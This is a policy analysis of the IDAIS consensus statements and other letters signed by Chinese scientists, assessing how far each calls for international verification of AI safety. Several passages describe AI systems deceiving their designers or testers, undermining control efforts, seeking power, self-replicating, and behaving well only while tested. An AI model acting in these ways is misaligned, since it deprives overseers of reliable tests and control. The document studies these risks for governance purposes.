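| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or build one at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | How closely people must supervise when an AI system does much of the work on its successor |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | Which increases are undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or breaches of the biological and chemical weapons conventions | How much help beyond textbooks and search engines is substantial |
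| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out, by itself, attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm | How to estimate the damage from an attack that took place only in a test |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How to trust the results of tests on a system that may be misleading its testers |

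Some of these lines ban systems with certain abilities, while the one on power seeking bans a behaviour. For cyberattacks, the signatories chose a ban on ability, which is stricter. A developer would break the rule by building a system that could launch a ruinous cyberattack, even if nobody ever connected it to a network. A ban on behaviour would let the developer build the system and promise to contain it.

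Enforcement would begin with governments registering domestic models and training runs above set thresholds. National regulators would then adopt "globally aligned requirements", and an international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the global standard. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

If a country let its developers skip tests for deception, the auditors would find its rules too weak, and other countries would close their markets to its AI products. The country would keep control of its own laws, but its companies would lose foreign sales. Such a scheme works only if the large markets take part and are willing to shut each other out. The United States and China could most easily ignore it, because they have the biggest domestic markets and the most advanced developers.

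The signatories also asked for "multilateral institutions and agreements" to govern AGI development, with enforcement mechanisms. This puts the text on step 5, although the auditors it describes would examine a country's regulations and might never enter a laboratory. Step 5 is a safer reading than step 6 because the red lines forbid particular abilities without limiting the general pace or scale of development. There is still a case for step 6, since an enforced prohibition legally limits what a state may build.

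The signatories of the short Beijing text did not say who would carry out the audits, whether the institutions would belong to the UN, or how a country could appeal. They did say that developers would have to show convincingly that a system will not cross a line, for instance by "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". They also repeated the call for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

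### Venice, September 2024

In Venice, the participants worked on how to stop anyone from crossing the red lines set in Beijing. Of the IDAIS statements, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers international institutions in the most detail. The signatories asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over capabilities, and proposed three processes.

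The first is a set of emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would make a national authority responsible for detecting and responding to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would commit to register models, report incidents and draw up contingency plans, and would agree on tripwires, which are warning signs chosen in advance that set off a planned response. The body would ensure that states implement a minimum set of such measures. Over time, it could also set standards and use verification to enforce them, again with market access as a reward or penalty.

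The second process is a safety assurance framework for developers. It introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of ability below a red line that show a model may be approaching it. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer must submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment.

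A safety case must argue that a model will not do something dangerous even in situations its testers did not think of, so good test results are not enough. The Venice signatories admitted that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. If states enforced the rule strictly today, it might work as a ban on models above the threshold, because no developer could meet it. The signatories did not discuss that possibility.

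The third process is research on verification, paid for by global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This looser phrase replaced the one-third target of the first two statements. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what happens during training, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They hoped such methods would eventually let one state verify another's declarations about large training runs.

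This last idea goes well beyond the Beijing statement. A country would let others check what its laboratories had done with their computers, in addition to what its laws require. The Venice plan therefore starts on step 3, with incident reporting, and moves to step 5 as verification improves. The signatories also said that, in the longer term, states should build a regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". This would belong on step 6, but they gave no details of how it would work.

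Al-Sibai's *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* describes the Venice statement as strong on remedies but relatively vague about the risks and how they would arise. It also notes that the signatories did not say whether the new bodies would be part of the UN. The criticism of vagueness is only partly fair, because the statement refers to the Beijing red lines for the dangers it addresses. The omission about the UN matters more in a study of Chinese views, because the Chinese government wants the UN to have the central role.

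### Shanghai, July 2025

By the fourth meeting, participants were discussing deception as a present danger as well as a future one. They declared that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. Such behaviour comes close to the fifth Beijing red line, although that line requires a system to mislead people consistently.

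IDAIS summarises the statement as three requests. Governments should make developers of advanced models carry out rigorous safety evaluations, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should design systems to be safe from the start.

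The word "verifiable" is the main advance on the Beijing statement. A rule against "undue" power seeking is hard to check, because two honest inspectors could disagree about the same system. A rule that no model may copy itself to an outside server during a specified test is much easier to check, but it protects less, because a model that recognises the test may behave well until it is over. The Shanghai signatories asked for verification and warned in the same document that systems can deceive the people who check them. That warning probably explains their third request, because if testing a finished system can't settle whether it is safe, the design has to provide some of the assurance.

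The proposed body puts the statement at least on step 4, which covers shared standards and red lines. The statement reaches step 5 if the body would verify compliance itself. The summary's phrase "coordinate on standards and verification" could mean either an inspectorate or an office where national authorities compare their methods.

NetEase dates the signing to 25 July and calls the text the Shanghai Consensus. It is separate from the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the same year. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that the scientists signed the Shanghai Consensus on the sidelines of the conference, where the Chinese government published its own action plan for AI governance. The timing gave the statement a large official audience, but it may also lead readers to confuse the scientists' requests with the government's.

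### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, focused more narrowly on attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. The participants warned that groups or individuals with "minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. Few other predictions in the series can be checked so soon. The participants expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a danger further ahead.

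Their main proposal on cyberattacks is that governments and developers jointly choose thresholds of cyber capability, and that any model reaching one be tested before deployment. If the results warranted it, the developer would delay wider release while trusted defenders got early access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The delay need not be permanent, and even after release the developer would check users' identities before giving them the most dangerous functions. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement by Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, gives the full text in both languages.

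The signatories wanted these thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but they did not specify who would be party to the compact. Each government could make one with its own developers, which would require no international agreement, or several governments could make a single compact with each other, which would belong on step 4. The Chinese wording refers to the governments of various countries, which slightly supports the second reading but is not conclusive.

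In their section on biology, the signatories recommended that developers of open-weight models study and adopt training-data filtering, which removes the most dangerous biological material so that the model never learns it. They conceded that filtering is not a lasting solution by itself, but thought it might slow the spread of dangerous knowledge until stronger safeguards exist. This delay matters most for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. Developers of closed models can also monitor users and train their systems to refuse requests, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove such protections.

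These requests could be costly for Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues note that China began to put more weight on AI as a source of growth after DeepSeek released R1, an open-source model, in January 2025. Chinese scientists who want legal thresholds for open-weight releases are asking for limits on a strategy that has served Chinese developers well. They could reply that the limits would apply to everyone, and only to models with dangerous abilities.

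The signatories gave leading AI jurisdictions "a particular responsibility for coordination" and named the United States and China. The Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements had not singled out any country. This responsibility includes no promise by either government to limit its own programmes. Throughout the text, the signatories treated non-state actors as the threat, warning that abilities once "concentrated in states" were reaching terrorists and lone individuals. They did not ask states to give up using AI for their own cyberattacks.

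This focus may be why the two sides could agree. Rival governments have a common interest in keeping such tools away from criminals, and can pursue it without inspecting each other. The requests therefore require less trust than those made in Beijing or Venice. Governments would share warning signs of attacks with each other and coordinate mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can catch customers who try to buy dangerous sequences. Each leading jurisdiction would build its own capacity to evaluate models. The word for this capacity is "domestic" in the English text and *zizhu* in the Chinese, a term for self-direction that Chinese policy documents also use about technological self-reliance. Neither version provides for an outside examiner.

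The London statement therefore clearly reaches step 3, and it reaches step 4 on the more generous reading of the compact. The scientists were dealing with a danger they expected within months, and an inspectorate takes years to build, so the statement doesn't mean that they had given up on verification. By October 2026 some scientists were again asking for an international body. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports on an open letter, signed by Bengio and Hinton among others, about containment and incident reporting for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

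The two London texts differ in several places. Tsinghua AIR presents the English as the original and the Chinese as the official translation.

| Subject | English text | Chinese text, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Main request to states | "commit to prevention efforts" | commit to working together to guard against these threats |
| Harm from cyberattacks | "Some damage is now likely" | Some degree of damage is now hard to avoid |
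| What is at stake | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without government authorisation, whether organised groups or individuals |

The first difference is the most important. A government could satisfy the English sentence by protecting its own power grid, while the Chinese sentence commits states to act together. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English report from Yao's institute, also refers to "coordinated prevention efforts". So Tsinghua gives the cooperative version to readers in both languages. The English statement supports this version too, since the signatories call elsewhere for coordination across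 jurisdictions.

The difference in money and lives looks like a translator's mistake. The difference in how non-state actors are defined could matter to lawyers from both countries if the text ever became a treaty. The Chinese definition excludes hackers whom a government has hired or authorised, while the English one might still include private contractors. It would be rash to infer a political purpose from this.

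### The five statements on the scale

| Meeting | Most demanding international request | Highest step clearly reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | A coordination process and a global network of research institutions | 2 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | An international audit of national rules, and multilateral institutions with enforcement | 5 |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body that later verifies compliance | 5, with a long-term aim on step 6 |
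| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate standards and verification | 4, perhaps 5 |
| London, April 2026 | Shared threat information and thresholds fixed in a legal compact | 3, perhaps 4 |

The requests became much more ambitious between the first and second meetings and more modest by the fifth. Because the organisers chose a different subject each time and different people signed, the column is not a reliable measure of how Chinese opinion changed.

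### Who signed

CHAI's press release lists the same 19 names that IDAIS later published for Ditchley. The count below uses the lists on the IDAIS site for Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. "China-based" covers everyone who works in mainland China, whether or not they are scientists.

| Meeting | All signatories | China-based | Share | China-based people signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
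| Ditchley Park | 19 | 4 | 21% | 4 |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 54% | 9 |
| Venice | 31 | 11 | 35% | 4 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | 47% | 8 |

The four lists contain 43 signatures from 25 people based in China. Counting by Chinese surname instead would raise the Ditchley figure from four to seven by adding Dawn Song of Berkeley and two others who work outside China.

Tsinghua IIIS names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories of the London statement, together with Bengio, Russell and "numerous" others. At least two signatories were therefore based in China, and this was the fifth statement Yao had signed.

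Yao is the only China-based person on all four earlier lists, though Zhang Ya-Qin may be a second. Zhang helped to convene the Venice meeting, and both Al-Sibai and an IDAIS page hosted by FAR.AI name him as a signatory, but the Venice list itself omits him. The FAR.AI page is unreliable on such points, since it also marks McGurk as a signatory at Ditchley, where the original list does not include him. If Zhang did sign, the Venice figure rises to 12, but the total remains 25 because he had already signed an earlier statement.

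Five others signed three times: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Another five people signed twice, and 14 signed only once. Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one, though a scheduling conflict could explain this as easily as a change of mind.

Not all of the 25 are scientists. Fu is a former diplomat, Tian Suning is an investor, and Brian Tse leads Concordia AI. IDAIS describes Hu Naying, of the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as a senior business executive. The other 21 are researchers and heads of technical organisations. Two of them, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi of Fudan University in Shanghai, work on policy and international relations.

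The group is also concentrated in a few institutions. Seven of the 25, including Fu, are at Tsinghua, and they account for 17 of the 43 signatures. Half of the others work at Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Fudan. Five come from business, including the heads of Zhipu and the AI security company RealAI, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of the developer StepFun. Nobody lists a post at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei.

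Location also seems to have mattered. Seventeen of the 25 first signed at a meeting in Beijing or Shanghai. A professor who would not fly to Italy to discuss AI risk may well attend a two-day meeting in their own city, so the low Chinese share at Ditchley and Venice probably reflects travel and invitations as much as conviction.

Seventeen China-based people have endorsed outside verification by signing at least one of the two texts that clearly reach step 5, Beijing and Venice. Without Fu and Tian Suning, there are fifteen. This is a small number, but each of them signed a specific request. However, they signed whole documents, and someone who cared mostly about research funding may have accepted the passage on audits in order to reach agreement.

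### A small group with good access

The signatories may speak only for themselves. The conveners decide whom to invite, and they have little reason to invite researchers who think the danger is imaginary. Anyone who dislikes the draft can leave without signing, and outsiders may never hear of it. This process would produce a unanimous text even if most AI researchers in China disagreed with it. The growth from four signatories to 15 is therefore little evidence of wider support, because a larger group chosen the same way would be just as unrepresentative.

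Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the scientists' seniority matters more than their number. Yao trains some of the country's best computer scientists, and Xue advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues describe Yao, Xue and Fu as key policy entrepreneurs, people who bring new ideas into government. The scientists also handed two of the statements to Chinese officials in person. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang Ya-Qin claims that many governments, "including China", have drawn on IDAIS statements in making policies and regulations.

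Zhang, a founder of the series, gave no example of a rule that came from it. His claim is plausible for domestic measures, but no Chinese law contains the international audit that he signed up to in Beijing. Even if he is right, his reply shows only that the signatories may influence policy. It does not address the objection that they may not represent their colleagues.

Closeness to the state also makes the signatures harder to interpret, but the content of the statements indicates that the signatories were not simply repeating the government's line. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London texts never mention the UN, although Chinese diplomats insist on its central role. In Beijing and Venice the signatories also asked for audits and verification that would extend to China's own regulation and, eventually, its laboratories. Western participants may have supplied some of these ideas, but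 Zhou's missing signature in Shanghai suggests that the Chinese signatories were free to refuse them. Most of those who signed more than once had seen the first text before they signed again.

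## Other letters and consensus documents signed by Chinese scientists

Outside IDAIS, Chinese scientists have put their names to open letters, a paper in *Science* and two international research agendas. These texts range from a single sentence to long technical reports, and from calls for more research to calls for a ban. One might expect Chinese scientists to sign documents about shared research and red lines more often than calls for a pause or a ban, because halting development would conflict most directly with the Chinese government's hopes for growth from AI.

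### Two texts from the spring of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute letter that Zeng Yi's team asked about in its survey, called on AI laboratories for a six-month pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the laboratories didn't act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

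The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" mentioned no treaty or international body. A verifiable pause that covered all key actors would have needed some agreement between the United States and China, but the letter did not say how to reach one. The pause would have restrained American companies first, since Chinese developers were still behind OpenAI, so a Chinese researcher had no obvious patriotic reason to refuse to sign.

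The letter has 31,810 signatures. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence reported in April 2023 that "some Chinese professionals" had signed, but it did not name them or say how many had signed.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't ask governments for any specific action, so the statement doesn't reach even the first of the six steps.

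More than 370 people had signed the statement at its launch, including three Chinese researchers, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The three were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At least two more professors at mainland institutions signed later: Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University. A research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance also signed, but the Center for AI Safety gives no location for either. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who isn't a scientist, signed as well.

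Counting Chinese scientists by surname would be even more misleading here than at Ditchley, because well over a dozen signatories with Chinese names work at American universities and companies.

The several hundred names that the Center displays first include many of its most famous signatories, but not Andrew Yao or Xue Lan. Five months later Yao signed the Ditchley statement, which also warns of existential risk, so his absence doesn't show that he doubted the danger. He may have missed the earlier text, disliked its comparison with nuclear war, or changed his mind over the summer.

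### A paper in *Science*

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. According to Tsinghua University's Chinese-language announcement, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), the paper has 25 authors, led by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao. At least three of the 25 work in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue. The paper warns of large-scale social harm and malicious use as companies turn to systems that pursue goals on their own. It proposes combining technical safety research with government oversight that can adapt as the technology changes.

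Co-writing a paper is usually stronger evidence of support than signing an open letter. Most signatories first see a letter in its final form, whereas scientists who co-write a journal article normally see drafts and can object to them. Readers still can't tell who wrote which recommendation.

The three Chinese authors Tsinghua named in its announcement are closely connected. Yao chairs the academic committee of the institute that Xue directs, and Zhang sits on that committee. Tsinghua mentioned no author from a Chinese company or another Chinese university, though a university would naturally highlight its own people. Within a week of publication, it had posted a Chinese translation of the whole article, which made its professors' warning easy to find in China.

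### Research priorities agreed in Singapore

Singapore's government has hosted two conferences where experts drew up a common agenda for AI safety research. Over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Zeng Yi took part in the 2025 conference, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), but attendance alone does not show that he endorsed every priority.

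The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists a steering committee of 14 people, including Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Tse. These five are the largest national group on the committee, ahead of the four members from American organisations. One of the three lead writers also came from Concordia AI.

Nine more people from mainland universities and research institutes contributed. Four are at Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory, two are at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang University have one each. Another five contributors work for Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. By contrast, nobody from Alibaba or Huawei is on the IDAIS lists from Ditchley to Shanghai. All contributors took part in their individual capacities, so their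 participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

The contributors describe the text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They mainly ask governments and companies to agree to share information and collaborate on research, which puts the text on step 2. Some of the research would prepare for later steps. For example, the contributors want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, which would belong on step 3 if governments adopted it. They also want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which any inspectorate would need.

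Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". Blomquist and colleagues were less optimistic, warning that some safety research also makes systems more capable. The contributors partly address this by making an exception for sensitive intellectual property. If they are right, though, a Chinese scientist gives up very little by joining.

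The passages on open-weight models are less comfortable for Chinese developers. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and that many incidents of misuse involve open-weight models. They propose that, before releasing a model, developers test what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Alibaba publishes open-weight models and one of its staff contributed to the report, though a recommendation to study a safeguard is easier to accept than a law that requires it.

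Zeng is not among the contributors to the 2026 edition, and none of them lists a post at DeepSeek, Tencent, Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during a session of the UN General Assembly, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". This clearly reaches step 4. It may reach step 5, since it also calls for the lines to be "verifiable", but it doesn't say who would verify them or whether the UN would have a role.

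The signatories do not say what the red lines should be. The organisers give examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on releasing AI systems that could cripple essential infrastructure, and on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. They say all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already accepted the last of these. The organisers also say that the campaign endorses no particular line and that their examples may not reflect every signatory's views, so the signatures do not show that the Chinese signatories were criticising their own state.

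The Global Call for AI Red Lines has 13 China-based signatories, ten of them at mainland universities and institutes. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue are on its main list of prominent supporters. Its *Individual Signatories* adds Huang Tiejun, Tang Jie, Zhan Xianyuan and Liang Zheng, who is vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua. A professor at Guangzhou University and a teacher at Guizhou Normal University also signed. The other three are the founder of a Beijing law firm, a manager at a technology company in Tianjin, and Tse.

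Some organisations signed in their own names, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu. Unlike an individual employee's signature, Z.ai's represents the company's position. None of the largest American developers signed as an organisation, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed personally.

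Zhou Bowen and Zhang Hongjiang did not sign. Zhang's reason can't be an objection to red lines in general, because he signed the more specific list drawn up in Beijing in 2024. Zhou did not sign the Shanghai statement either, but he later joined the steering committee in Singapore. As the director of a state-backed laboratory, he may be happy to shape research but careful about making demands of governments, or he may simply dislike petitions.

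### A prohibition on superintelligence

A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, made a more drastic request. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly backs the project.

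At least two senior scientists in China, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, have publicly supported a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both. The Institute also lists a Peng Zhang among the AI company executives who signed. Zhipu's chief executive has that name, but the Institute does not identify the company.

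The signatories don't say who would impose the ban. It would belong on step 6 if states bound one another to it, but each government could instead pass its own law. They also don't say who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus. A Chinese supporter might expect Chinese scientists to have a large say in that decision, or might expect a UN panel to make it.

A ban on superintelligence can also disrupt a signatory's work less than a pause would. In 2023 a six-month pause would have stopped work that companies were about to start, while a researcher who thinks superintelligence is decades away can support banning it and keep training ordinary models. But for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, as the leading American companies say they do, the ban would end the most valuable projects in the industry.

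### Two documents from 2026

In July 2026, participants in a meeting at the Vatican adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, sometimes called the Rome Declaration. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through verification and evaluations. The participants wanted states to have the means to slow down together, since no state will slow down if it can't see whether its rivals are doing the same, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

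The declaration also opposed fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and halt them, and called for a treaty to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Verifying a slowdown would require outside checks on laboratories, so the declaration reaches step 5 and points to step 6.

The published text does not list its signatories. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a notice from a group of former world leaders, names two of them, Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege. Neither is Chinese, and it is unknown whether any Chinese scientist signed. Even a complete list without Chinese names would be weak evidence about Chinese scientists' views, because the meeting was organized around Nobel laureates, and very few of them live in mainland China. Yao, for example, won the Turing Award rather than a Nobel Prize.

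In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. These four all work in North America, and it isn't clear from their names alone whether any co-author works in China. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against Chinese scientists' support for international structures to keep advanced AI safe.

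### Do milder demands attract more Chinese names?

The last column below covers people at universities and research institutes in mainland China. It leaves out staff at companies and at Concordia AI, but includes Tang Jie because he is also a professor.

| Document | Main demand | All signatories or authors | At mainland universities and institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause, by moratorium if necessary | 31,810 | Unknown |
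| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Recognition of the risk | More than 370 at launch | 3 at launch, at least 5 later |
| Paper in *Science*, May 2024 | Research and government oversight | 25 | At least 3 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Shared research | Over 100 | At least 1 participant |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An enforceable agreement on red lines | More than 300 prominent people, and others | 10 |
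| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition | 71,390 | At least 2 |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Shared research | About 120 | 13 |
| Vatican declaration, July 2026 | The means for a coordinated slowdown | Not published | Unknown |

The counts fit the hypothesis, but they are not directly comparable. The two highest are 13 for the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, and 10 for the call for red lines, while only two Chinese scientists are known to have signed the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition. The organisers of the first two documents name all their supporters, whereas the figure of two comes from a newsletter and a newspaper that picked out famous people. Eight more Chinese names would bring the superintelligence statement level with the red lines call. Those eight would make up only about one in 9,000 of its signatures, so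 a check of the whole list could easily find them.

The percentages are no better as a guide, because the names were collected differently. Thirteen people are about 11% of those named in the Singapore document, while two are about 0.003% of the 71,390 who signed the superintelligence statement. Anyone could sign that statement online, whereas Singapore's organisers needed participants for a conference and worked with Concordia AI, which knows the Chinese safety community well.

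The extinction statement endorses no policy, yet it has fewer known Chinese signatories (at least five) than some documents from 2025 and 2026. This suggests that mild wording was not the main factor, but timing also complicates the comparison. The statement came out before the first IDAIS meeting, when few Chinese scientists had contacts at Western safety organisations. Growing contact could explain the higher numbers since then, without any preference for research or red lines.

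Tracking the same people across documents avoids some of these problems. In the next table, a dash means that the organisers do not display that person's name.

| Scientist | Extinction statement | Red lines call | Superintelligence statement | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed | Signed | Signed | Steering committee |
| Andrew Yao | — | Signed | Signed | Steering committee |
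| Xue Lan | — | Signed | Unknown | Steering committee |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Unknown | — |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Signed | Signed | Unknown | — |
| Huang Tiejun | — | Signed | Unknown | — |
| Tang Jie | — | Signed | Unknown | — |
| Zhou Bowen | — | — | Unknown | Steering committee |

At least two of the four Chinese scientists on the main red lines list, Yao and Zhang, also signed the stronger call for a prohibition a month later. Their signatures rule out a strong form of the hypothesis, that senior Chinese scientists avoid calls to stop development altogether.

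A weaker claim, that such calls attract fewer Chinese scientists, remains plausible. Zhou's choices fit it, as does the presence of Alibaba and Huawei staff in Singapore, since a technical agenda seems to attract people who avoid political demands. Zhipu is a counterexample, because the company and its founder both signed the red lines call but nobody from Zhipu contributed to the Singapore text. The evidence leans towards the weaker claim but doesn't prove it. A full count of mainland signatories on the pause letter and the superintelligence statement would largely settle the question.

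### What a signature leaves unknown

A signature shows that someone was willing to publicly support a particular text on a particular date. The shorter the text, the more exactly it matches the signatory's view. The extinction statement is a single sentence, so Zhang Ya-Qin could hardly have signed it for the sake of some other passage. A contributor to the longer Singapore Consensus may care about agents that follow hidden instructions but have no opinion on loss of control.

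Signatures don't show why people signed, even when the statement is short. Yao and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both support the superintelligence statement, but they probably want the ban for different reasons. A Chinese scientist might sign out of fear for humanity, or because American companies seem closest to superintelligence and a ban would hold them back. The difference matters because the second motive would weaken as Chinese companies caught up.

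Some signatures may also be false. Organisers of open letters let anyone submit a name, and the Future of Life Institute invites people to report signatures added in error. For the red lines call, the organisers review each submission and confirm it by email. The risk is small for well-known scientists, who would soon hear about a false signature and could disown it.

A missing name is much harder to interpret than a signature, because organisers rarely publish whom they asked. Suppose China has 200 senior AI researchers, and the organisers of a letter write to the 20 they know. If ten sign, half of those invited agreed, but only 5% of the whole group is on the list, and readers cannot tell the ten who declined from the 180 who were never asked.

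Unequal invitations could produce the pattern the hypothesis predicts. If the organisers of a research agenda invite 20 Chinese scientists to sign and the organisers of a ban invite five, the agenda will collect four times as many Chinese names even if everyone is equally willing to sign both. Researchers could test for this by asking organisers for their invitation lists, or by showing the same scientists all the texts and asking which they would sign.

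Excluding the pause letter and the first Singapore Consensus, the documents above carry at least 33 signatures from only 22 people at mainland universities and institutes. Seventeen of them signed just one document. Zhang Ya-Qin, Yao and Xue account for 12 of the 33 signatures, so a new letter signed by these three would add almost nothing to what is known about other researchers in China.

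## What individual Chinese scientists say and write

Several well-known Chinese scientists describe the dangers of AI as strongly on their own as they do in joint statements, but are much vaguer about international institutions. Zeng Yi, who has been the most specific, has proposed two new international groups but gave neither any stated power over AI developers.

### Zeng Yi on tools that could end humanity

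A few days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, Zeng explained in the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, why he took the risk seriously. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), he wrote that in the long term, superintelligence might compete with people for resources and regard them as people regard ants. He considered the short-term danger more pressing, because current AI has no real understanding. It can make errors that nobody foresees, and it could take part in an operation that threatened human survival without knowing what life and death are.

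Zeng calls AI a tool and thinks this is part of the danger. Others who call it a mere tool often mean that talk of extinction is far-fetched. Quoting only half of Zeng's argument could make him sound like a sceptic, or like someone worried mainly about superintelligence.

He made the same case on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the official record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), he offered his "personal view" that near-term and long-term AI both carry a risk of human extinction. He said that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and wanted AI kept out of negotiations between countries, where it might exploit distrust.

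Zeng made his two proposals in the same summer. In the newspaper, he suggested a Global AI Safety Committee with every country as a member. He did not say what it would do, so it can't be placed on any of the six steps. At the Security Council, he suggested a working group on AI for peace and security, in which experts would study the dangers and help Council members decide. The working group belongs on step 1, shared assessment. Like Chinese diplomats, he also told the Council that the UN must play a central role. However, he wasn't repeating an announced policy when he proposed the committee, because the Chinese government only announced its support for discussing an international AI institution under the UN four months later.

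Zeng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a later paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, calls the list "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains the choice of those five prohibitions. The paper starts instead from how a disaster would unfold. Something triggers a fault, the AI system fails, and the failure spreads until it threatens everyone. Good red lines would interrupt this sequence at each stage. In a power grid, for example, operators could block dangerous commands, catch a fault quickly, and forbid the AI system to rewrite the rules for distributing electricity, so that one error stays local.

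From this analysis they derive four red lines, which they say can accommodate the five from Beijing.

| Red line | What AI must not do | Beijing red lines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Bypass or mislead the people who supervise it | Deception, power seeking |
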